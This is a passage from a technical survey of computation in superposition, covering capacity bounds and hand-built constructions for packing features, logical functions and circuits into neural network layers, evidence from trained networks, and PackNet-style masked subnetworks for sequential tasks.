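Shi and colleagues point out that keeping pairs of directions apart does not guarantee that a layer can recover a sum of them. If k features of strength 1 are active, the readout of any one feature contains noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/n). In the layer with 1,000 neurons and 22,000 features, ten active features give noise of 0.1 against a signal of 1. If all the features were active, the noise would be 4.7. Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random would barely reduce the noise, because the squared overlaps of M unit directions in n dimensions always add up to at least M(M−n)/n. That minimum is 21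 per feature here, compared with 22 for random directions.

Guaranteeing good behaviour for every possible combination takes more neurons than achieving it for typical ones. Ten overlaps of 0.2 could all have the same sign and add up to 2, twice the signal. To keep the worst case below half the signal, no overlap may exceed 0.05, and the same calculation then gives 16,000 neurons instead of 1,000.

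The exponential count is less surprising when measured in bits. Identifying which ten features are active takes about 122 bits if there are 22,000 possible features, and about 267 bits if there are 485 million. So the list of possible features can be very long even though the activations on any one input carry little information.

### What the toy models learned

The small networks trained by Elhage and colleagues used some of this room once the features were sparse. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature appears, while keeping it in a shared direction adds noise to other features, so the outcome for each feature depended on its importance as well as its sparsity.

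To measure sharing, they calculated the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has Dᵢ = 1. In a plane with five features arranged as a regular pentagon, each feature has inner products of 0.31 with two others and −0.81 with the remaining two. The squares, including the feature's own 1, add up to 2.5, so each feature occupies 2/5 of a dimension and the five together fill the two available. The fractions can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

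The trained networks also arranged features as pairs of opposite directions (1/2 of a dimension per feature), triangles (2/3) and tetrahedra (3/4). These shapes hold between 1.3 and 2.5 features per dimension, far fewer than exponential packing would. Shi and colleagues note that the shapes also depend on the training objective and on which features occur together.

In a simpler model by Scherlis and colleagues, which the survey also covers, features are independent, have a mean of zero and differ in importance. Partial sharing can be optimal only if the features' *kurtosis* (the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power) is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. If a feature is usually 0 and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability, its kurtosis is 1/p, where p is how often it is active, so partial sharing can be optimal only if the feature is active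 on fewer than a third of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute the absolute values of all its features with fewer hidden neurons than features. The absolute value of a signed feature normally takes two ReLUs, since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). When the features were sparse, the network learned to share neurons between them. In one pattern, a feature wrongly excited another feature's output, and a second neuron inhibited that output enough for the final ReLU to remove the error.

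### Counting the functions

The absolute-value network shows that functions can share a layer, but not how many can. Adler and Shavit derive a limit for logical functions in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. In their setup, a layer receives m features, each on or off, and must produce m′ new ones. Each output is the AND of two inputs, so it is on only if both are on. For example, a layer could compute "this is a French text about cooking" from "the text is in French" and "the text is about cooking".

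Each ordered list of m′ pairs specifies one version of this task, and the same architecture must be able to compute every version by changing only its weights. Different lists require different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂ N bits, where N is the number of possible lists.

Adler and Shavit turn this into a proof in which Alice sends Bob a message. She encodes the message as a list of functions and sends only the weights of a network that computes them. Bob runs the network on every input, works out which functions it computes, and recovers the message. If the weights took fewer bits than the message, Alice and Bob could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. The proof assumes nothing about the activation function or the connections, and it also applies to systems that aren't neural networks.

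10,000 inputs form 49,995,000 pairs, so specifying the pair for one output takes log₂(49,995,000), or 25.6, bits. Specifying the pairs for 10,000 outputs takes about 256,000 bits. At 2 bits per weight, which Allen-Zhu and Li measured for stored facts, the network needs at least 128,000 weights. A square matrix with that many weights is 358 neurons wide, compared with 10,000 neurons if every output had its own.

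In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits to compute m′ outputs. A layer of n neurons with a fixed number of n × n matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds a number of bits proportional to n². It can therefore compute at most a constant times n²/log n outputs, written O(n²/log n). With one matrix and 2 bits per weight, 1,000 neurons could compute no more than about 65,000 ANDs over the same number of inputs. Doubling the width raises the limit to 231,000.

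The next table compares storing features with computing them. The storage figures assume overlaps of at most 0.2. The computing figures assume one square matrix, 2 bits per weight and as many inputs as outputs.

| Features | Neurons that are enough to store them | Neurons without which a layer cannot compute them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 921 | 358 |
| 10 million | 1,612 | 15,000 |
| 10 billion | 2,303 | 572,000 |

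In the top row, the storage figure is higher than the computing figure only because it is an upper estimate and the computing figure is a lower limit. The exponential gap between storage and computing becomes visible with more features.

### Which functions the limit covers

The limit applies to a network that must be able to compute any function in a large class. Adler and Shavit state that it does not apply to a particular function. Suppose output 1 is the AND of inputs 1 and 2, output 2 the AND of inputs 2 and 3, and so on. One rule describes all 10,000 outputs, and an architecture designed for this task would need hardly any adjustable bits. A network needs the 256,000 bits to allow for any assignment of input pairs to outputs, whereas functions with a common structure can need far fewer.

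Almost half of those bits specify the order of the outputs. If the network only had to compute the right set of ANDs, in any order, the count would fall to about 137,000 bits, or a matrix 262 neurons wide. The order matters if a later layer has fixed weights, because each weight is set for a particular output, but it wouldn't matter if that layer could adapt to any order.

Allowing errors weakens the limit but does not remove it. Adler and Shavit use a set of 10,000 test inputs, each of which switches on exactly one output, and count only how the network assigns outputs to inputs. If the network may be wrong on 10% of them, it still needs about 92,000 bits. The result depends on this choice of inputs. Only 10,000 of the 49,995,000 inputs with two active features switch on any output, so a network that left every output off would be right on 99.98% of those inputs.

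Converting bits to neurons also depends on the weights' precision and the network's depth, because a deeper network has more matrices at the same width.

Adler and Shavit suggest how the argument might extend to language models. If training one architecture on sufficiently different reorderings of a text of r words always produced different functions, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits. They leave this unproven, and most reorderings of a text are meaningless, so a model need not distinguish them all.

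### A network that comes close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any list of m′ ANDs exactly with O(√m′ log m′) neurons, as long as at most two inputs are active at once. This number of neurons is only about √log m′ times the lower bound, ignoring constants.

Each input feature has a *code*, a small random set of neurons that become active when the feature is on. Any two codes share only a few neurons, so the average activity over a feature's code is 1 if the feature is on and a small number if it is off. A threshold at ½ separates the two.

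The computation gives each output its own random set of neurons, called an *output channel*. Both inputs of the AND feed into every neuron in that output's channel with weight 1, and each neuron adds a constant −1. If both inputs are on, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1 and the neuron fires. If only one is on, the sum is 0 and the neuron does not fire.

Because channels overlap, some neurons fire wrongly. A neuron in two channels can receive one active input from each and reach a sum of 1, although neither AND is true. The next step averages over the whole channel, where such neurons are a small minority. The network then writes the outputs into new codes, and a final threshold sets the remaining noise to zero. The outputs have the same clean form as the inputs, so any number of these blocks can be stacked without errors accumulating.

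The construction multiplies the readout matrix by the writing matrix in advance, and the network uses only their product, an n × n matrix. The network therefore doesn't need a layer of m neurons to read out all the features and write them back.

An input that feeds many outputs activates so many channels that their overlaps are no longer rare. Adler and Shavit therefore call an input heavy if it appears in more than m′^(1/4) outputs, which is ten when m′ = 10,000. At most 2,000 inputs can then be heavy, because 10,000 ANDs have 20,000 input slots. Each heavy input gets one random code that it reuses in all its pairings. Outputs that combine a heavy input with a light one need a further subdivision and a special gate that detects when two heavy inputs are on together.

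Sparsity matters even more here than in storage. With v active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about v × 2ᵛ, ignoring logarithmic terms. That factor is 8 for two active inputs and 10,240 for ten, so the construction is practical only for extremely sparse features. Adler and Shavit list this exponential growth as a limitation of their work.

### Why published bounds differ

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study how to compute the ANDs of all pairs of m inputs at once, which sounds harder. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of two particular inputs, they average all the neurons connected to both. Other active inputs make some of these neurons fire wrongly, but only a small fraction of them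 when few inputs are on.

If each of the m inputs has its own neuron in the layer before, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as √m. For 10,000 inputs, √m is 100, and the layer makes about 50 million ANDs readable. Under Adler and Shavit's limit, an arbitrary ordering of the same 50 million outputs would require at least 24,600 neurons, assuming 2 bits per weight and one square matrix.

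The results don't contradict each other. The ANDs of all pairs, in a fixed order, are a single function, so the weights need not specify which pairs to combine. The 50 million readouts contain the information about which output is which. Hänni and colleagues construct these readouts from the weights and do not count them as part of the layer. Shi and colleagues attribute the different rates to the tasks, the inputs on which each guarantee holds, and the resources each result counts. They reject the simpler explanation that one network is exact and the other approximate, because thresholding makes a readout exact if its error is below ½.

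| Result | Task | Neurons, apart from constants |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma | Store m′ features | log m′ |
| Hänni and colleagues, separate inputs | All pairs of m inputs, approximately | log⁸ m |
| Hänni and colleagues, inputs in superposition | The same | √m, apart from logarithms |
| Hänni and colleagues, layers in sequence | Circuit layers with m′ gates each | m′^(2/3), apart from logarithms |
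| Adler and Shavit, construction | Any ordered list of m′ ANDs, exactly | √m′ log m′ |
| Adler and Shavit, lower limit | The same | at least √(m′ log m′) |

The fairest comparison of the two constructions uses arbitrary gates whose outputs must be clean enough to feed further layers. Adler and Shavit say the other construction needs about m′^(2/3) neurons and a number of layers that grows with the problem, whereas theirs needs a constant number of layers. For a million outputs, ignoring logarithmic factors in both, the other construction needs 10,000 neurons and theirs needs 1,000. In circuits several layers deep, accumulated noise causes further problems, which the next section covers.

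Logarithms can also be too large to ignore. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million inputs. With an allowed error of 0.1, the formula multiplies this by 100, giving 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as if each pair had its own neuron. The formula describes growth for very large m and isn't an estimate for a real layer.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable before any training. For each pair, the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. The total is large only when both inputs are on. So being able to read a function from a trained layer is weak evidence that the network learned or uses it, and a count of readable functions can greatly overstate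 what the layer was trained to compute.

### Do trained layers compute in superposition?

Researchers have found two of these mechanisms in small trained networks. Adler and Shavit, in later work with Dan Alistarh, found output channels in networks that had learned logical formulas through ordinary training.

The other case began as a dispute described by Shi and colleagues. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the set-up had mixed some linear overlap between the features into the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

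Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the task without the mixing. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, the network shared its neurons across all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Copying one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons switched the strongest output to that other feature in every pair they tested. The network computed all the functions with shared neurons, although its outputs were too weak, at about 81% of the correct slope. Training can find such solutions, but in this task it did so only under an unusual measure of error.

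### More neurons with the same number of weights

The lower limit applies to the number of bits in the weights, and it implies a number of neurons only for dense square matrices. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding neurons while keeping the number of weights fixed. They trained a network with one hidden layer, then split each hidden neuron into two or four, each of which kept a different part of the original's incoming weights. Splitting duplicates the outgoing weights, so they deleted the smallest weights in the network until the total number of weights was the same as before. They then trained the split network and the original for the same additional time.

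The main test task uses clauses, each the AND of four inputs, and no input belongs to two clauses. The network must output whether at least one clause is true. With eight clauses and eight neurons, the original network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when the inputs of each clause were kept together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

Kong and colleagues explain the gain by counting collisions, where one neuron receives all the inputs of two different clauses. In the original network every neuron connects to every input, so every pair of clauses collides in every neuron. A random split into α parts divides the expected number of collisions by about α^(2k−1) for clauses of k inputs, or 128 for α = 2 and k = 4. But a random split can also scatter a clause, leaving no neuron with all four of its inputs. By their formula, the original network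 needs about 41 neurons to keep the risk of scattering any of the eight clauses below 5%. With only eight neurons, a random split would scatter about 43% of the clauses, which may explain why it did much worse than the informed split.

They measured interference by summing each feature's fraction of a dimension, as Elhage and colleagues defined it. A higher total means less sharing. They also measured the average cosine similarity between the neurons' weights, which is lower when neurons respond to more distinct inputs.

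| Network that began with eight neurons | Total dimensions, 8 clauses | Cosine similarity, 8 clauses | Total dimensions, 32 clauses | Cosine similarity, 32 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9 | 0.29 | 7.7 | 0.26 |
| Split by clause | 7.0 | 0.15 | 16.9 | 0.11 |
| Split at random | 6.8 | 0.17 | 13.8 | 0.11 |

Some of the increase in total dimensions is automatic, because the total can never exceed the number of neurons and, with 32 clauses, the original network was already close to its maximum of eight. The drop in cosine similarity is better evidence that the neurons became more specialised. When Kong and colleagues varied the number of neurons, accuracy improved more where total dimensions had risen more and cosine similarity had fallen more, although this correlation does not prove that lower interference caused the gain.

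On images, random splitting helped substantially only when layers were very narrow. The networks received features that CLIP, an existing image model, had extracted from photographs in 100 categories. Splitting raised accuracy from 32.7% to 51.3% for a layer that began with four neurons, from 76.4% to 77.1% for 32 neurons, and from 79.2% to 79.3% for 128. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers.

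A control experiment gave the additional neurons random incoming weights, so several neurons could share an input and others could lose it entirely. Starting from four neurons, the control did as well as the proper split (51.0% against 50.9%), so the additional neurons alone account for the gain there. Starting from 64, the control reached 78.1%, below both the original network (78.6%) and the split one (78.8%). Keeping the inputs separate therefore mattered in wider layers, where splitting improved the result only slightly.

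Counting the weights also leaves out the information in their positions. Recording which of four new neurons received each weight takes 2 bits per weight. Kong and colleagues call this negligible compared with the stored value of the weight, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that a trained weight holds the same amount of information. Unlike random positions, the positions in the split by clause contain information about the task, because the experimenters used the known clauses to place the weights. The split's 99.4% accuracy therefore depends on information that the original network had to learn from examples.

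## How many whole circuits fit in one network?

Circuits are harder to pack than functions computed in a single layer, because their errors carry over from one layer to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, by Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq, describes a way to pack circuits into one network and estimates how many fit by calculating the resulting noise.

There are T circuits, each a small network with d neurons per layer, and one large network with D neurons per layer and the same depth. At most z circuits are active on any one input. The large network has to run the active circuits and keep their errors small compared with the signal.

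Suppose the network has D = 1,024 neurons per layer and each circuit needs d = 8. If every circuit has its own neurons, the network holds D/d = 128 circuits, which can all be active at once without interfering with one another. But each circuit has only 8² = 64 weights per layer, so 128 circuits use 8,192 of the layer's 1,048,576 weights, less than 1%. If circuits could share neurons and still use every weight, there would be room for D²/d² = 16,384. The number of unrelated circuits cannot exceed this ceiling because the weights must contain enough bits to specify them all, and the same constraint limits the number of functions in one layer. This calculation assumes that a weight in the large network holds as much information as a weight in a small circuit.

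### Copying circuits onto shared neurons

The construction divides each layer of the large network into d groups, here eight groups of 128 neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second group, and so on. Two neurons of the same circuit, which often fire together, therefore never share a network neuron. Each circuit neuron has copies on S network neurons, spaced at regular intervals within its group. The intervals follow a rule based on prime factors, which ensures that two circuits share at most one network neuron within a group. Averaging the S copies gives the circuit neuron's value.

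With S = 4, the network might hold 384 circuits, three times as many as would fit if circuits shared no neurons. Each circuit then occupies 32 of the network's 1,024 neurons, each of these neurons is part of 12 circuits, and each circuit shares neurons with about 48 others.

For every circuit t, the large network has to read the copies in one layer, apply the circuit's own weights wₜ, and write the results onto the copies in the next layer. If Uₜ is the matrix that reads and Eₜ the matrix that writes, the weight matrix of the large network is a sum over all circuits:

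W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T.

Subtracting one term would delete one circuit and leave the others in place, just as subtracting one product deletes one fact from an associative memory. The construction also reshuffles the copies in every layer, so circuits that share a neuron in one layer seldom share one in the next. Linsefors and Bushnaq didn't notice that this was necessary until they wrote the code.

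The calculation assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, since otherwise their errors could add up systematically. It also assumes that an inactive circuit's activations are zero and stay at zero despite a little noise. If a circuit lacks this robustness, adding two neurons can provide it. For circuits of eight neurons, this raises d from 8 to 10 and lowers the upper limit from 16,384 circuits to about 10,500.

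### Three sources of error

The *overlap error* occurs because an active circuit puts its values on neurons that inactive circuits also use. If an inactive circuit shares one of its four copies with an active one, it reads a quarter of the active circuit's value instead of zero. Two circuits overlap with probability dS²/D, which is one in eight here. The mean squared error is therefore ⅛ × (¼)² = 1/128, and the typical error is about 0.09 for a signal of size 1. In general, z active circuits cause an error of about √(zd/D) in an inactive one. The number of copies cancels out because adding copies makes overlaps more frequent but reduces the error from each one.

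The *propagation error* comes from carrying earlier errors through another layer. Layer 1 has none, because the construction places the inputs exactly where that layer needs them. The weights of inactive circuits stay in W whatever the input is, so layer 2 multiplies the false readings from layer 1 by those weights. This produces new false values, some of which land on neurons that an active circuit is using.

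Every one of the T circuits can carry noise back in this way. Each contributes a mean square of zd/D for the false reading times d/D for the overlap on the way back, so together they contribute

T × (zd/D) × (d/D) = zTd²/D².

The overlap error depends only on the active circuits, but the propagation error grows with the total number of circuits the network stores. A single-layer test cannot detect the propagation error unless the experimenters add noise to the inputs.

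The *ReLU activation error* occurs when noise wrongly switches a neuron on or off. It is negligible because the other two errors already cover it. Suppose the correct input to a neuron is −0.1, so its output should be zero, and noise of 0.3 raises the input to 0.2. The output is wrong by 0.2, less than the 0.3 already counted. If the correct input is 0.1 and noise of −0.3 switches the neuron off, the output is wrong by only 0.1.

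### The mistake in the first post

The earlier *Circuits in Superposition* correctly calculated the noise in a single layer but not how it grows from layer to layer. It counted interference from the signals of active circuits but did not track the remaining errors through the weights of inactive circuits. One of its authors later found a fault in the matrix that carries results out of the neurons. The matrix summed the read-outs of all the circuits, which is very noisy.

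If nothing suppresses the noise, each layer multiplies it by about √(Td/D), which is above 1 whenever there are more circuits than fit on separate neurons. With 384 circuits the factor is √3, or about 1.7, so an error of 0.09 in layer 1 would grow to 1.4 by layer 6 and exceed the signal.

The corrected construction uses the flat part of the ReLU to stop most of this growth. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits receives an input of zero or less, provided that the noise is small, and its output is exactly zero. Noise can pass only through the neurons of active circuits. With one active circuit, that means 32 of the 1,024 neurons. Errors in inactive circuits then no longer accumulate, while the typical error in an active circuit at layer l grows only to

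√((l−1) × zTd²/D²).

For 384 circuits with one active, this gives 0.15 in layer 2 and 0.34 in layer 6. Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively expect any network that computes in superposition over several layers to confine each circuit to a small share of the neurons, because a connection that carries signal also carries noise.

### How the limit depends on the number of active circuits

To keep the average error small, zTd²/D² must be small. For D = 1,024 and d = 8, the formula gives these errors in an active circuit, for a signal of size 1 and without constant factors:

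| Circuits stored | One active, layer 2 | One active, layer 6 | Four active, layer 2 | Four active, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 16,384 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

At the parameter ceiling, the noise in layer 2 is as large as the signal even if only one circuit is active. Keeping the noise to a tenth of the signal would limit the network to about 164 circuits, hardly more than the 128 that fit on separate neurons with no noise.

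Requiring every circuit to work on every input lowers the limit further. There are about Tᶻ ways to choose which z circuits are active, apart from a factor that depends only on z, and the largest error among so many cases is well above the typical one. For normally distributed noise, the largest of n errors is about √(2 ln n) times the standard deviation. Since ln n is roughly z ln T, the mean square gains another factor of z and a logarithm. Linsefors and Bushnaq conclude that the number of circuits is at most of the order of

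D²/(z²d²),

up to logarithmic factors. The next table shows where the noise reaches the size of the signal under each condition, again without constant factors.

| Active at once | Limit from the average error | Worst-case limit, logarithm dropped | Worst-case limit, logarithm kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 2,140 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 635 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 194 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 256 | 62 |
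| 11 | 1,489 | 135 | 37 |

If we drop the logarithm, the worst-case limit falls to 128 at about z = 11. Above that, separate neurons hold more circuits than shared ones. If we keep the logarithm, the crossover is at about z = 5. Both figures are rough because the constants are unknown. The crossover value of z grows only with the square root of D/d, so quadrupling the network's width doubles it.

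The number of copies sets a similar limit. If an inactive circuit shares a neuron with each of the z active circuits, its error can reach z/S, where S is the number of copies of each circuit, so the construction needs more copies than active circuits. But a circuit with S copies uses S(S−1) ordered pairs of neurons in a group, and no two circuits may use the same pair. A group of 128 neurons has 128 × 127 = 16,256 such pairs, enough for at most 8,128 circuits with two copies each, or 123 with the 12 copies each needed for z = 11.

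### Rotations with hand-written weights

Two December 2025 posts listed on the *Comp-In-Sup* page of the internet forum LessWrong tested packings of this kind with hand-written weights. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Linsefors and Bushnaq applied their construction to circuits that each rotate a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in every layer.

An ordinary rotation passes on even the smallest noise, so it doesn't meet the requirement that inactive circuits stay at zero. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore gave each circuit an *on-indicator* α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not. The circuit rotates its vector only if α is 1. Each layer also cleans up the indicator with two ReLUs:

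new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

Any α below 0.25 becomes 0, and any α above 0.75 becomes 1. The indicator takes up two of each circuit's four neurons.

Because all the circuits now contained the same indicator, their weights were correlated, which broke one of the assumptions. The solution was to split each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and the circuit's deviation from that average. The network stores the average in a separate matrix, with small negative weights that make its interference average out to zero.

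The main test used 1,000 neurons per layer, 557 circuits and six copies of each circuit neuron. If each circuit had its own neurons, the network would hold 250 circuits, and the number of parameters sets an upper limit of 62,500 circuits. The network performed five rotations in a row with one, two or three circuits active. An error of 1 or more meant the output was no better than a guess.

With one active circuit, the average circuit beat guessing for the first four rotations. When the test included inputs with two or three active circuits, it did so for the first three. All 557 circuits beat guessing for the first two rotations when one circuit was active, but only for the first when two were. With three active, at least one circuit failed to beat guessing on the first rotation.

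The theory predicted the errors well while they were small, but its later predictions were much too low. For the fifth rotation with one active circuit, the formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03, but the measured error was at least 1. The calculation assumes that noise never switches on neurons that serve only inactive circuits. In the test, noise did switch on such neurons, and they let through more noise, which switched on more neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this a "seizure" and think it began in the on-indicators of inactive circuits.

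In the discussion under the post, one of its authors states that the construction works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For this network, that is 250 circuits, exactly as many as fit on separate neurons. For D = 1,024 and d = 8, it would be only 65. If the same threshold held at other sizes, a network would have to be 2,500 times as wide as each circuit, or 20,000 neurons for circuits of eight, to hold ten times as many circuits as fit on separate neurons. The number of circuits may grow quadratically, but this offers little advantage at the sizes tested so far.

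Extra layers that only remove noise might help. Hänni and colleagues use such layers in their construction for deep logical circuits, where n neurons can run layers of about n^1.5 gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. But this correction rounds each value to the nearest allowed one, so it suits an indicator of whether a circuit is on, not an arbitrary angle. For the rotations, the same circuits stay active throughout, so the network could more easily store the correct indicators at the start and copy them from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq avoided this shortcut because they expect earlier computations in a real network to determine which circuits are used later.

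### A packing without errors

In the other post, *Ping pong computation in superposition*, Alex Gibson reaches the D²/d² ceiling of 16,384 circuits without error by allowing only one circuit to be active at a time. Gibson divides 1,024 neurons into 128 blocks of eight and identifies each circuit by an ordered pair of blocks, which gives 128² = 16,384 circuits.

To run the circuit (3, 7), the network receives the circuit's input in block 3, together with a code for each of the two blocks. The weights from block 3 to block 7 are the circuit's first layer. Other circuits use the weights from block 3 to the other 127 blocks, so the contents of block 3 would normally reach those blocks too. The code for block 7 prevents this by adding a large negative number to the input of every neuron outside block 7. This leaves only block 7 active, and it contains the correct output of the circuit's first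 layer. The next layer sends that output back to block 3 in the same way, using the circuit's second set of weights, and the values keep moving between the two blocks until the circuit has finished.

The circuits share all their neurons, but each has its own weights connecting those neurons. Setting one circuit's 64 weights to zero in every layer would delete it without changing any other circuit. The propagation error disappears because the negative inputs silence every unused block. A gate set from outside could have a similar effect.

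The block codes need extra neurons. Gibson tested the construction with 16,384 randomly chosen circuits in a network 1,280 neurons wide, and a more compact code would reduce the width to 1,159. Loading and unloading the values adds two layers. The test covered only one layer of computation, but Gibson argues this is enough because a layer's output has the same format as its input. That argument is sound for an error-free construction, since no noise can build up between layers.

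Gibson notes that the construction does not directly extend to several circuits active at once. If circuits (3, 7) and (5, 9) ran together, blocks 7 and 9 would both have to be open. The contents of block 3 would then also flow into block 9 through the weights of circuit (3, 9), causing an error as large as a signal.

The network also receives the circuit's identity as part of its input. In the discussion under the post, Gibson came to doubt the set-up because information about a circuit might enter through this input instead of being stored in the network. A reader agreed that this was a good argument against the set-up and suggested considering only circuits that are very deep compared with the network's width.

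### Whether networks tolerate noise between layers

Gibson designed an error-free network because he is sceptical of any solution that leaves noise in the intermediate layers. A network can greatly amplify a small change in its activations. If each layer doubled an error, ten layers would multiply it by 1,024. *Circuits in Superposition 2* leaves constant factors out of its formulas, and this amplification could make them very large. Gibson prefers networks that work perfectly on most inputs and fail completely on the rest, because he can calculate exact numbers for them. In the rotation test, errors grew far beyond the predictions within five layers, which supports his concern about constants.

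Some evidence suggests that language models suppress small errors instead of amplifying them. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that small disturbances to the activations in an early layer had almost no effect near the end of the network. They then compared individual directions that probably correspond to features against mixtures of two such directions. For example, they found a direction for gender by averaging the differences between activations on pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

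A network that corrects errors without losing information should respond more readily to a real feature than to a mixture of features, which is more likely to be noise. A fitted exponent, p, measures this difference. It is 2 if the network treats feature directions like any others, and higher if it responds more readily to them than to their mixtures. The median was 2.30 for directions found from sentence pairs and 2.02 for random directions. Exponents for sentence-pair directions were above 2 in all six language models tested, which had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters.

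The difference is small in practice. If a network is equally sensitive to two features, an exponent of 2.3 means an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single feature to have the same effect. The true exponent may be higher, because the directions are estimates of the model's real features. In a small denoising network whose features were known, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) identifies this kind of correction as the mechanism behind the n^1.5 growth in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the models might have learned to be robust, or might pull unusual activations back towards typical ones, without correcting individual features.

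The construction also keeps most neurons off, whereas about 20% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 are active at a time. Linsefors and Bushnaq regard this low activity as a side effect of using single ReLUs. The difference of two ReLUs, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), is flat both below 0 and above 1, so it can suppress noise even when both neurons are on.

### Whether training finds such packings

People chose the weights in all these packings, so the packings are not evidence that training would find them. The closest trained example is the network of 50 neurons that computes 100 functions when training minimises the fourth power of the error. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) compared it with hand-designed versions. When each neuron served the same number of features but overlaps were left to chance, the error measure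 was 1.67 times that of the trained network. Rearranging the features to reduce overlaps lowered it to 1.12 times. *Circuits in Superposition 2* also requires its copies to have small overlaps and an even spread. But the trained network has only one layer of neurons, so it has no propagation error, and it is not known whether superposition would still arise in a deeper network.

Linsefors has also trained small one-layer networks, with very preliminary results. With clean inputs, each circuit connected to many neurons. After she added noise to imitate a later layer of a deep network, each circuit used only a few neurons, as the theory predicts. She trained these networks on squared error, which she thinks is probably the wrong measure for encouraging superposition.

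Language models may not need many independent circuits to store many facts. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that recalling a fact may take only a shallow circuit, which gives errors fewer layers to build up in. A model can also use the same neurons for facts with the same answer, such as producing "Paris" for both the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France. When Bushnaq began to break the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent pieces, he rarely found more of the simplest pieces than there were neurons in a layer. He calls these results very early, and he doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight.

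## How many tasks fit in masked subnetworks?

Even if ordinary training doesn't pack circuits tightly, an experimenter can deliberately divide a network by recording which weights each task may use. Most work of this kind dates from 2017 to 2022 and concerns image classifiers that learn one task after another. Its aim was to prevent forgetting, so the experiments measure how well a network performs old tasks after learning new ones. They seldom measure how deleting one task affects the others.

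### Freezing some weights and reusing the rest

In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) began with VGG-16, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. In each layer they set the smallest half of the weights to zero, retrained the rest briefly to recover accuracy, and then froze those weights. They trained the zeroed weights on a second task, such as recognising bird species, then zeroed the smallest 75% of them, retrained and froze the others, and moved on to the next task. Each task uses its own weights and all those frozen for earlier tasks, which it cannot change.

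Later tasks therefore have no effect on earlier ones, as long as the operator applies the right mask. But the supply of free weights shrinks quickly. If each new task keeps a fraction f of the remaining weights, (1−f)ᵏ of the network is still free after k tasks. With f = 0.25, about 5.6% is free after 10 tasks. The first task gets 25% of the weights and the tenth gets 1.9%. If each task needs at least 1% of the network for itself, 12 tasks fit with f = 0.25 and 22 with f = 0.1. Equal shares of 1% would allow 100.

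VGG-16 has about 134 million weights that the tasks can share. ImageNet used 67 million of them, the next task 16.75 million and the one after that about 13 million, which left 37 million for a fourth. When Mallya and Lazebnik varied the order in which they added tasks, error on recognising car models was 16.0% when that task was added first, 18.3% when it was second and 19.9% when it was third. The next table gives error rates for networks holding all four tasks, averaged over the possible orders.

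| Task | Separate network | Packed, half of ImageNet's weights freed | Packed, three-quarters freed | New output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 29.3% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 22.6% | 25.7% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| Cars | 14.0% | 18.1% | 15.8% | 56.4% |
| Flowers | 8.7% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 20.5% |

The last column shows how well the ImageNet features work without any new weights below the output layer. They already distinguish most of the flowers, so each added task can use less than a complete network. When the cars task was added first, it reached 17.8% error with only 5% of the network's weights reserved for it.

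This sharing makes earlier tasks hard to remove. The bird classifier uses the ImageNet weights, and any task added after it may use the bird weights. An operator could delete the newest task without affecting the others, but deleting the ImageNet weights would damage every other task.

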